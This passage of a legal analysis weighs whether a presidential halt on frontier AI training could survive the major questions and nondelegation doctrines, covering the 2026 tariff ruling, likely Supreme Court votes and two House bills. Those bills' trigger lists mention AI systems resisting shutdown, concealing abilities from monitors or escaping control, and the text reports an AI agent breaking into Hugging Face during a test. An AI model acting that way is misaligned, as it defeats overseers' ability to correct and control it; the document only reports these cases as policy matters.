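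Political significance is easier to show. The heads of leading developers have publicly asked for a slower pace, and the president has publicly refused. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful systems. The poll suggests that many voters care who controls the technology, but it does not show that they want a halt, because a shutdown switch is not a ban on training. Gorsuch's third trigger, intrusion on the states, gives less support for applying the doctrine. Although California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, states have no long tradition of governing how companies train models like the one they have with leases.

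The government's position on novelty is weak. No president has used any of the three statutes to stop AI training inside the country. The best recent precedent is from June 2026, when, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration created a de facto licensing scheme by restricting Anthropic's models and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Government lawyers could use that description to argue that the power is no longer new. However, both steps concerned access to existing models, and the one toward OpenAI was a request. A few months of practice is also very little compared with the decades of hospital rules in *Missouri*.

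In response to foreign reactions to those restrictions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats in July to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" over the country's technology, according to a Reuters report relayed in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A developer might quote his request as a denial that the power exists, but it would carry little weight because Rubio was reassuring foreign governments, not interpreting a statute.

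A statute's age matters mainly when an official finds a large new power in an old law. The government lost *Nebraska* when the HEROES Act was under 20 years old, and won *Missouri* when the Medicare provisions were over 50. The DPA, which is the basis for the domestic ban, is 76 years old and became law before anyone had trained a neural network of practical use. The trigger applies to it with nearly full force because the government would be finding a power to forbid research in a law about defense production. The trigger applies much less to the export letters, which use an eight-year-old export control statute for something closer to its usual purpose.

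The government's best point is that the Commerce Department has some expertise in advanced AI, whereas the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention knew little about rental housing. Commerce controls exports of the chips that developers use, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with the developers' agreement. The developers would answer that knowing how to test a finished model doesn't qualify the department to judge whether an entire class of future models is too dangerous to build. They would add that the officials who administer the DPA specialize in getting factories to produce more.

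### The two bills in Congress

The last trigger is Congress's attention to the subject. In *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, Roberts treated an active debate in Congress as a sign that the executive was trying to settle a matter that legislators had kept for themselves. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Two House bills from July 2026 come closer to a halt.

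Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

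- interference by the system with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitor
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The response must be proportionate, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

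The bill contains no power to forbid a training run, and it does not clearly cover the event that gave it momentum. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, but the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

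The second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, does cover development. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the things the bill lists, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

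An order under Section 8 would differ from the example order in several ways. It must name the developer and the model, and describe the practices that create the risk. A first, provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. To keep a single model on hold for twelve months, the secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals. It is also doubtful whether Section 8 would cover a training run that had not begun, because the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

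Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not read any other law as allowing such a restriction unless that law referred to Section 8. If Congress enacted the section, an order that relied on such a risk would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. A president might try to avoid Section 8 by relying on a danger that is serious but not yet imminent, which is how many people describe superintelligence.

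Neither bill is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, but there was still no new bill text a week later, when Broadband Breakfast reported on both bills. The kill switch bill was then in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If it lapses, he will be better placed to revive it afterwards, because he is joining the leadership of a House that Democrats will control.

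### How much weight unpassed bills carry

A developer would say that the bills show Congress is still deciding whether anyone should have the power to halt AI development, and on what conditions. It would also quote the bills' sponsors. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in July that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and Lieu said the government should have "clear authority" to shut down rogue systems. These statements sound like an admission that the government lacks such authority now.

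The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about using measures that Congress considered but did not enact as evidence. In *Brown & Williamson*, O'Connor relied on the six tobacco laws that Congress had passed and expressly declined to rely on the bills it had rejected. Later majorities were less careful. In the OSHA case, the Court mentioned that the Senate had voted to disapprove the vaccine rule, although the House had not. In *Nebraska*, Roberts noted that a single Congress had considered more than 80 bills on student loans.

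The older caution about failed proposals is sound when the question is what a statute means. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Court warned that a failed proposal is a particularly dangerous guide to an earlier law, partly because members of Congress may have thought the existing law already did what was proposed. The FRONTIER Act would forbid courts to read other laws as allowing a suspension, and the government could argue that its sponsors would not have needed this provision unless another law allowed one. The developer would answer that the sponsors were reacting to the June restrictions and wanted to remove any doubt. Neither inference is strong, because six sponsors in 2026 have no special knowledge of what Congress meant in 1950.

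The bills are better evidence on whether the question is major, because that depends partly on how people see it today. They show that members of both parties consider a power to stop frontier AI important enough to need its own statute, with findings, time limits and a route to court. They do not show that Congress has refused such a power, as it arguably had with the emissions programme in *West Virginia*, because neither chamber has voted on either bill and four months in committee does not amount to a rejection. A floor vote against the development clause in Section 8 would help the developers considerably more.

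### The case that a temporary halt is not major

The government would first argue that the order forbids little. It applies to a handful of companies, whereas earlier cases involved 84 million workers or 43 million borrowers. The companies may keep selling their existing models, continue research and train new models below the threshold. The order takes no property and ends after twelve months. The companies would postpone most of the spending or use the same machines for other work, so the true cost is that of delaying a few very large training runs by a year. Some of the companies have themselves asked for a slower pace, much as many health organizations supported the mandate in *Missouri*. Presidents have often made national security decisions that cost particular firms a great deal of money.

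A judge who measures the order by its immediate effects might accept this argument, but the precedents make it hard to win. The Court treated both the last eviction ban and OSHA's emergency rule as major, even though the ban was due to expire after two months and OSHA expected its rule to last six. It considered the power each agency claimed as well as the measure itself, and the government's reading of "allocate" would let the president renew the order or lower its threshold.

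The government's own evidence would also weaken its case. To show that the halt was reasonable, it would have to persuade the court that the next generation of models could endanger the country. The more convincing that evidence, the harder it would be to maintain that stopping the models was a routine matter of managing supplies. A developer could make this point by quoting the order's own account of the danger. Most judges who apply the doctrine would therefore probably find the example order major.

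A president could make a court less likely to apply the major questions doctrine by narrowing the order. If officials had evidence that one training run was dangerous, they could stop that run for 90 days and explain why, much as Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require. Less money would be at stake, and the decision would depend more on technical facts about one model. But every other developer could keep training, so an order narrow enough to avoid the doctrine would probably not halt work on superintelligence.

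## The 2026 tariff ruling and the claimed exceptions for emergencies and national security

If a court found that the example order raised a major question, government lawyers would argue that the major questions doctrine still does not apply. They could claim an exception for powers that Congress gives to the president personally, for emergency statutes, or for foreign affairs and national security. The Supreme Court justices discussed such claims most fully in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the 20 February 2026 ruling against the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA.

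### The tariffs and the statute

Early in 2025, Trump declared one national emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and another over trade deficits. Citing IEEPA, he put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often. In two days that April, the trade-deficit duty on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% and then to 125%, which brought the total duty on most Chinese goods to 145%. The government collected more than $200 billion while the tariffs were in effect, according to The Regulatory Review.

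IEEPA applies once the president finds an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad and declares an emergency over it. The statute lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", and eleven objects, such as the transfer or importation of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Trump relied on "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart.

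Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in two suits and won in each lower court that ruled. The Supreme Court agreed with them, 6–3. It dismissed one of the suits, which two of the businesses had filed in Washington, because only the Court of International Trade could hear a tariff case.

### What six justices agreed on

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the Court's opinion, and Justices Gorsuch, Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson joined its central part. They held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government could not name another statute in which "regulate" covers taxing. When Congress wanted presidents to set tariffs, it used words such as "duty". IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. The majority ruled only on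 tariffs and left the limits of "regulate" undecided.

Much of that reasoning would not help a developer, because a halt raises no revenue. But the six justices also noted that no earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and they considered this strong evidence that the power did not exist. A developer could make the same argument about the DPA, which no president has used to stop a line of research in its 76 years.

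The government could quote a different passage, in which Roberts distinguished *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976) partly because IEEPA lacks "such sweeping, discretion-conferring language". In *Algonquin*, the Court let President Gerald Ford charge licence fees on imported oil under a statute that allowed him to "adjust" imports and to take such action "as he deems necessary". The DPA's allocation clause has almost the same phrase as that statute. However, the oil statute also mentioned duties in the preceding subsection, and the allocation clause has no comparable reference to forbidding research.

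### What only three justices joined

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Roberts cited the government's estimates that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that deals reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. He concluded that a power of that size needed clear authorization from Congress, and rejected exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs. Because only three justices supported this part, it is a plurality opinion and does not bind other courts as a majority opinion would.

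Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary. She noted that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 powers, and that a power to impose tariffs would be the only one of them that raises revenue. Jackson added that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 showed that Congress wanted the president to be able to freeze and control foreign property. Levin, writing in The Regulatory Review, sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that he would have decided any point about IEEPA differently without the doctrine.

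Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He agreed that the tariffs were major but thought Congress had authorized them clearly enough. President Richard Nixon had put a 10% tariff on nearly all imports in 1971. An appeals court upheld it under the words "regulate ... importation" in an older statute, and Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years after that ruling. A president who ordered a halt on AI training would have no comparable precedent.

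### Powers given to the president personally

Supporters of a presidential exception argue that the doctrine developed in cases about agencies, whose unelected officials might stretch an old statute to expand their role. They add that a president answers to the whole country, and that when Congress names the president in a statute, it chooses the official with the broadest responsibilities. Both the DPA and IEEPA name the president.

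In 2021, Biden cited a 1949 procurement law to order federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated. Appeals courts disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine applied. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied it to his order in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) and *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), but the Ninth Circuit held in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) that the doctrine does not cover the president's own actions. Biden ended the mandate the month after that ruling, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated the ruling because the case was moot, so it no longer binds any court.

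Roberts did not discuss this exception separately in the tariff case, but he required clear authorization from "the President". Gorsuch explained that the danger may be greater with presidents, because a president who gains a doubtful power can veto any bill that would take it back, and because agency officials report to the president anyway. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports another Supreme Court ruling that supports his point about agency officials, by giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. A stricter rule for agencies than for presidents is hard to justify if the president also controls what agencies decide.

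Kavanaugh's dissent does not support an exception for presidents either. He tested Trump's claim against the factors the Court uses for agencies and never suggested that a president was exempt from them. All six justices who accept the doctrine have therefore written or joined an opinion that applied it to a president, and the other three reject it for everyone. Even if courts accepted the exception, a developer could sue the Commerce Department, which would issue the allocation orders and the export letters.

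### Emergency statutes

The government also argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly to cover emergencies it cannot predict, and requiring specific wording would defeat that purpose. This argument applies well to AI, since Congress could not have foreseen training runs in 1950 or 1977.

Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where the government had said that flexibility was the whole point of the student aid statute. He also worried about how long emergencies last. Dozens declared under IEEPA are still in effect, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis over four decades ago. The government maintained that courts cannot review a president's declaration, and Congress can end one only by passing a law that the president may veto.

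Kavanaugh answered that Congress has other means of control, above all its power to refuse funding. That power would be less useful against the example order, which could run for much of its twelve months before the next annual spending bill. He did not propose a separate exception for emergencies, and he, Thomas and Alito had joined the majority in *Nebraska*. A lower court therefore has a majority precedent against this exception, even though only three justices rejected it again in 2026. The exception would also do little to help defend the ban on domestic training, because the DPA's allocation power does not depend on a declared emergency.

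### Kavanaugh's case for a foreign affairs exception

The exception for foreign affairs and national security has much more support. Kavanaugh pointed out that in its earlier cases on foreign affairs statutes, the Court had not used the doctrine or any similar rule. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Ronald Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the settlement that freed the embassy hostages, though it admitted that no statute specifically authorized this. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the principal opinion found that a law authorizing military force after the September 11 attacks allowed the detention of an American who had fought with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. Kavanaugh thought both cases would almost certainly have come out differently under the doctrine.

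He then argued that neither of the doctrine's two justifications fits foreign affairs. The first is that the doctrine protects Congress's role as lawmaker, but the Court has long let Congress delegate power more freely in that area. He cited *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), about an arms embargo during a war between Bolivia and Paraguay, and a footnote in Justice Jackson's concurrence in the steel seizure case. The second is that Congress prefers to make major decisions itself. Kavanaugh believes Congress usually prefers to leave them to the president when the country's security is at stake, because threats are hard to foresee and the president has to respond to them.

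He had already made this argument in June 2025, in a concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. He wrote that in "national security or foreign policy contexts" the doctrine "does not reflect ordinary congressional intent". In his view, Congress normally means to give the president substantial authority and flexibility to protect the country, and a court defeats that intention when it requires unusually clear wording.

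Under Kavanaugh's exception, judges must still enforce any restrictions in the statute, and Congress can write narrow laws. The exception can apply even when an action has domestic consequences, since wars and trade agreements also have large effects at home.

### The plurality's answer

Roberts accepted that presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own and that Congress often wants to give them room to act. But the government had conceded that the president has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and Roberts saw no reason to expect Congress to use vague wording to give up a power that belonged to it alone. He also rejected the idea that a statute about very large problems must grant every large power its words could cover. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote. But he limited this answer to tariffs and set aside "other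 powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Gorsuch offered a more general test, which is whether the statute touches a power that the Constitution gives the president independently, such as commanding the armed forces or negotiating treaties. Where it does, the two branches' powers overlap, and the doctrine may apply with less force. That explains *Hamdi*, because Congress had authorized a military campaign for the president to command, and *Dames & Moore*, because the Court thought the president had some power of his own to settle claims with foreign governments. Trump could not point to any such power over tariffs.

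Gorsuch objected that Kavanaugh's exception would depend on the president's purpose and could therefore cover almost anything. Climate change and COVID-19 were global threats, yet the Court applied the doctrine to the power plant rule and the workplace vaccine rule. Kavanaugh replied that courts have never agreed on which presidential powers are "independent", so Gorsuch's test would cause chaos. Both tests are unclear in borderline cases, but Gorsuch's gives a clearer answer for a halt because the steel seizure case already held that the president has no power of his own to take over private industry at home.

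### What lower courts can take from the ruling

When the justices in the majority disagree about their reasons, lower courts usually follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, under a rule from *Marks v. United States* (1977). Kavanaugh doubts that this rule makes Roberts's discussion of the doctrine binding. He counts six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters, who would make an exception, and Kagan's group, who do not recognize the doctrine at all. He says the question is at least open.

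His count is accurate, but it does not mean a president would have six votes. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson ruled against Trump without relying on the doctrine, and they could do the same in a case about AI. A lower court reviewing the example order would also still have to follow the majority holdings in *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Nebraska* unless the DPA fell within a foreign affairs or national security exception, and no majority has said whether such an exception exists.

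Lower courts had not resolved this by autumn. The Harvard law professor Kristen Eichensehr wrote in an essay abstract that the tariff opinions leave unsettled "how—or if" the Court will apply the major questions doctrine in future foreign affairs cases (Legal Theory Blog, *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

The main follow-up so far is another tariff case. After his defeat, Trump imposed temporary tariffs under a law on balance-of-payments deficits. The Court of International Trade ruled against those too, and two businesses that argue Trump misapplied the law have asked the Federal Circuit to uphold that ruling, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*. The law expressly allows a temporary import surcharge, so the courts can decide whether he met its conditions without deciding whether the doctrine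 has exceptions. The case shows that judges remain willing to rule against a president on trade, but it gives little guidance on a halt.

### Whether a halt on domestic training is national security

No court has ruled on a halt to AI training, so any forecast is an inference from what the justices have written in other cases.

The government would first point out that the DPA exists to promote the national defense, and that Kavanaugh's 2025 concurrence refers to national security as well as foreign policy. It would add that *Hamdi* involved an American citizen held inside the United States, so an action can concern national security even when its target is domestic. The link to defense would be stronger if the president's findings described foreign spies stealing a model or a rival army using one.

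A developer would answer that Kavanaugh's reasons for exempting the tariffs were nearly all about other countries. IEEPA expressly concerns foreign affairs, the duties fell only on imports, and Trump used them as leverage in negotiations. None of that is true of a ban on an American company training a model in Texas with American money. The developer could also quote the footnote Kavanaugh relies on, which Jackson wrote in a case about steel mills that a president had seized to supply a war. Jackson distinguished internal from external affairs and said the strict limits on giving power to the president still apply to internal ones.

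The developer's answer is probably stronger on the allocation orders, at least if the executive order's stated concern is an accident in an American laboratory. The government would have a stronger argument on the export letters and the IEEPA limits, which concern foreign people, money and technology. A foreign affairs exception would therefore be most useful for defending those measures, which do less than the rest of the executive order to stop training in the United States.

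### Talks or a treaty with China

The government's position would improve if the president signed the order as the American half of a mutual pause with China. Kavanaugh stressed that Trump had used tariffs to obtain trade deals with several countries, including China. He also described how Trump put tariffs on India for importing Russian oil and reduced them after India, by the government's account, committed to stop. A president who offered to lift the halt if China refused to match it could likewise describe the order as a bargaining tool.

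Roberts and Gorsuch would be harder to persuade. Gorsuch counts negotiating treaties among the president's own powers, so he might apply the doctrine less strictly to a measure closely tied to an agreement. But the government told the Court that its tariffs supported deals worth trillions of dollars, and neither he nor Roberts accepted that as a reason for an exception. The president can negotiate a pause with China even if he has no power to forbid a Texas company to train a model.

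The form of the agreement would matter too. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate can bind companies directly if its terms take effect without further legislation, and the president might then not need the DPA. If its terms require legislation, the president cannot turn them into domestic law alone under *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), and Congress would have to pass a statute. Judges may read that statute narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply the law implementing a chemical weapons treaty to a local poisoning because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should apply.

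An agreement the president made without the Senate would be a weaker basis. The government would cite *Dames & Moore*, but in that case the Court relied on Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims against foreign governments. Presidents have no similar history of closing private research to carry out an agreement.

### Counting the votes

The nine justices who decided the tariff case are likely to stay for now. Alito confirmed in August that he would serve another term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). After the November elections, Stanton reported that Thomas had not announced a retirement either, and that the new Democratic Senate majority could block any replacement Trump proposed (*Samuel Alito's missed opportunity*, 2026).

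The last column of the table is inference, and it covers only the DPA ban on domestic training.

| Justice | Position on the tariffs | Likely vote on the training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | Unlawful, under the doctrine | Against |
| Roberts | Unlawful, under the doctrine | Probably against |
| Barrett | Unlawful, under the doctrine | Probably against |
| Kagan | Unlawful, on an ordinary reading | Open, leaning against |
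| Sotomayor | Unlawful, on an ordinary reading | Open, leaning against |
| Jackson | Unlawful, on an ordinary reading and committee reports | Open, leaning against |
| Kavanaugh | Lawful | Open |
| Alito | Lawful | Open |
| Thomas | Lawful | Open |

Gorsuch is the justice most likely to vote against the ban. In the tariff case he cited *Ex parte Burnett* (1857), about an Alabama town that had the power to license liquor sellers and set the fee at $1,000. The court held that such a high fee amounted to a ban and that a power to license did not include a power to prohibit. A developer could similarly argue that a power to allocate data-centre capacity does not let the president allocate none.

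Roberts would probably agree, since he wrote the main opinions in *West Virginia*, *Nebraska* and the tariff case, although his remark about other foreign affairs powers leaves him some room to disagree. Barrett is slightly less predictable, because she wrote in 2026 that clues "less obvious" than express words can be enough. The DPA's defense purpose and broad grant of discretion might count as such clues. She would still expect Congress to make the largest policy decisions itself, and nothing in the allocation clause indicates that Congress meant to let a president stop a technology.

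Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson are harder to predict. Kagan dissented in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, Sotomayor joined her both times, and Jackson joined her in *Nebraska*. The government would present the DPA as another broad grant of power that the Court should leave intact. But Kagan also asks whether Congress has ever delegated a power like the one claimed, or would be likely to, and she counted it against Trump that earlier presidents had never used IEEPA for tariffs. Jackson would look at the committee reports on the DPA. If they describe a law for supplying the military, she would have a further reason to reject the ban, since it wouldn't supply the military with anything.

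Kavanaugh's vote may depend on whether he regards the order as a national security measure or as domestic regulation. If he saw it as a national security measure, he would read the DPA without applying the major questions doctrine, but he would still have to find that "allocate" covers a ban. If he saw it as domestic regulation, the government would struggle with the factors he applied to the tariffs, because no president has read the DPA this way before. The government could borrow his argument that presidents do not lose their IEEPA powers by failing to use them.

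Alito joined Kavanaugh's dissent, but he also joined Gorsuch's strict account of the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia*, a domestic case. Thomas's separate dissent treats foreign trade more leniently than rules that deprive people of liberty or property. This suggests he could vote differently on a domestic ban.

If Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett all voted against the order, the government would need five of the other six justices. Even if Kavanaugh, Alito and Thomas voted for it, the government would still need two of the three justices who rejected the tariffs on ordinary statutory grounds.

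## Limits on how much power Congress can hand over

Even if the Supreme Court agreed that the Defense Production Act lets a president forbid large training runs, a developer could argue that the Constitution barred Congress from granting so much power. This argument relies on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without a principle to guide its use. Courts use the major questions doctrine, by contrast, to decide whether Congress granted a power in the first place.

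Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes Gorsuch drawing this distinction in the workplace vaccine case. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine keeps Congress from deliberately giving away its legislative power, while the major questions doctrine guards against "unintentional, oblique, or otherwise unlikely" grants. If the government loses under the major questions doctrine, Congress can pass a law that plainly grants the power. After a loss under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress would instead have to make more of the decisions itself, such as how dangerous a training run must be before an official may stop it.

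### The intelligible principle test

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress all the federal government's legislative powers, but Congress has always left some decisions to officials. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president raise or lower import duties by up to half to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad. The Court held that Congress may leave such decisions to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

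In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Kagan restated the test for the Supreme Court's majority. Congress must make clear what general policy an official has to pursue and where the official's power ends, so that courts and the public can tell whether the official followed its guidance. The more power Congress grants, the more guidance it must give. It can give an agency little guidance on how to define a "country elevator" for storing grain, but must give much more when the agency's decision will affect the whole economy.

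The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much power Congress can hand over, is "remarkably lax", according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). By the comment's count, the Supreme Court has struck down a statute under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. The Court has upheld laws that tell agencies to license broadcasters in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to limit air pollution as far as "requisite to protect the public health".

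### The two statutes that failed

Both 1935 cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, President Franklin Roosevelt's main law for reviving industry during the Depression. One section let him ban the shipment of oil producers had pumped beyond state quotas. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Court found that Congress had set no policy on whether or when he should impose the ban.

*Schechter Poultry v. United States* involved a Brooklyn poultry business convicted of violating a "code of fair competition". The National Industrial Recovery Act let the president approve such codes for trades across the country. It gave him little guidance beyond general aims such as rehabilitating industry and expanding the economy. The Court concluded that this gave him virtually unlimited power to govern American business.

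*Panama Refining* resembles the example order more closely, because the president's power in that case was only to forbid. But the DPA requires the president to deem a measure necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, a test the oil provision lacked. The developer's case depends on whether that test still limits the president if "allocate" is read to include "prohibit".

### Consumers' Research and Gorsuch's dissent

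*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their payments as a share of certain revenues, which was 25.2% in early 2022. Congress had set no rate or cap and required only that the payments be "sufficient" to support the programme. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the scheme, and the Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

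Kagan read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive. The statute also identifies who should benefit, and she read it as limiting the basic subsidies to services that are affordable, essential and already common in American homes. She refused to require a numerical limit, because a cap of $5 trillion would meet that requirement without restraining anyone.

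Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He has long wanted a stricter test, but he argued that the fund failed even the existing one. He considered the payments taxes and said the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. The companies' share had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, though the statute had not changed. He also accused the majority of rewriting the law, because the statute tells the FCC only to "consider" some of the criteria that Kagan treated as mandatory.

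Gorsuch's argument about context matters more for a halt than his argument about taxes. The phrase "just and reasonable" gives real guidance on a utility's prices because it has a long history in that field. In other fields, Gorsuch wrote, it may be little more than an instruction to go and do good. He also thought Congress must give "far more detailed instructions" when it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry.

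### The dilemma for a halt

A developer could turn the government's reading of the DPA against it with three premises:

1. The allocation clause covers the example order only if the president may forbid a use of a resource altogether whenever he thinks that would promote the national defense.
2. On that reading, Congress has set almost no limit on what the president may forbid, or for how long.
3. A power to stop an industry's main work requires substantial guidance from Congress.

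If all three are true, the government loses, because the clause authorizes the halt only if a court reads the clause so broadly that it becomes unconstitutional.

The government could challenge the first premise with a middle reading, under which the president may forbid a use only if that use itself endangers the country. This would cover a dangerous training run but not an ordinary business that the president disliked. However, the limit has to come from the statute. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court rejected the idea that an agency can cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to restrain itself, so the example order's twelve-month term and computing threshold would not cure one either. A judge could still read a danger requirement into the clause. But the first premise mostly holds, because Kagan had a list of criteria in the text to work with, while the allocation clause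 never mentions dangerous uses.

The second premise is more doubtful. Kagan wrote that even "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute around it, and a court could read "national defense" the same way. *Algonquin*, the 1976 case on oil import fees, supports the government more strongly. The Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to the law authorizing the fees partly because the president could act only as far as he deemed necessary to keep imports from threatening national security.

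The oil law, however, let the president only adjust imports, and only after a cabinet officer had investigated. The developer would add that "national defense" is a much better guide for dividing steel between tanks and cars than for deciding whether anyone may build a more capable AI model. An official dividing steel can ask how many tanks the army needs, but the decision about AI has no comparable measure. "Necessary" alone might serve as a ceiling, but the clause says "necessary or appropriate", which is looser than "sufficient". The "or" helps the government show that Congress granted discretion, but it also makes it harder to show that Congress limited that discretion. Under existing precedent, a court would probably still find a principle in the clause, though a weak one.

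All nine justices accepted the third premise in general terms in *Consumers' Research*. According to a later Notice & Comment post, the three main opinions emphasized proportionality and context in ways that lower courts may develop. But nobody knows how much guidance is enough. In *Whitman*, the Court accepted a few words about public health as sufficient guidance for an air-quality law that affected the entire economy.

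The dilemma is therefore more likely to persuade judges to read the DPA narrowly than to strike part of it down. Kagan wrote that courts should, if possible, read statutes as consistent with the Constitution. *The New Nondelegation*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, treats the major questions doctrine as a way for courts to avoid and enforce limits on delegation. It separates disputes over broad standards, such as "reasonably necessary or appropriate", from disputes over a statute's operative words, such as "modify". A halt would raise both, because the government needs a generous reading of "necessary or appropriate" and of "allocate". A judge who rejected only the generous reading of "allocate" could block the halt and still leave the military its power to obtain scarce supplies, which striking down the clause would remove.

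IEEPA is less vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge than the allocation clause. In his tariff dissent, Kavanaugh pointed out that IEEPA requires a foreign threat, lists exceptions, makes the president report to Congress, and ends an emergency after a year by default. A president can renew the emergency, but the allocation clause itself has no equivalent conditions.

### Broad grants in war and defense

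The government's strongest reply to the third premise is that courts have long accepted broad grants of power in war and defense. In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court let officials recover "excessive profits" from war contractors, although Congress had not at first defined the term. Decisions on wartime allocation also favor the government. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in his *Consumers' Research* concurrence that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security than elsewhere.

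Congress made such grants as early as 1794, when a law let the president stop all ships, including American-owned ones, from leaving American ports whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". The law is a useful precedent for the government because it let a president stop people from using their own property on little more than his own judgment. But it concerned foreign trade, and the president could impose an embargo only while Congress was out of session. The example order would run for a year, and Congress would be in session for much of that time.

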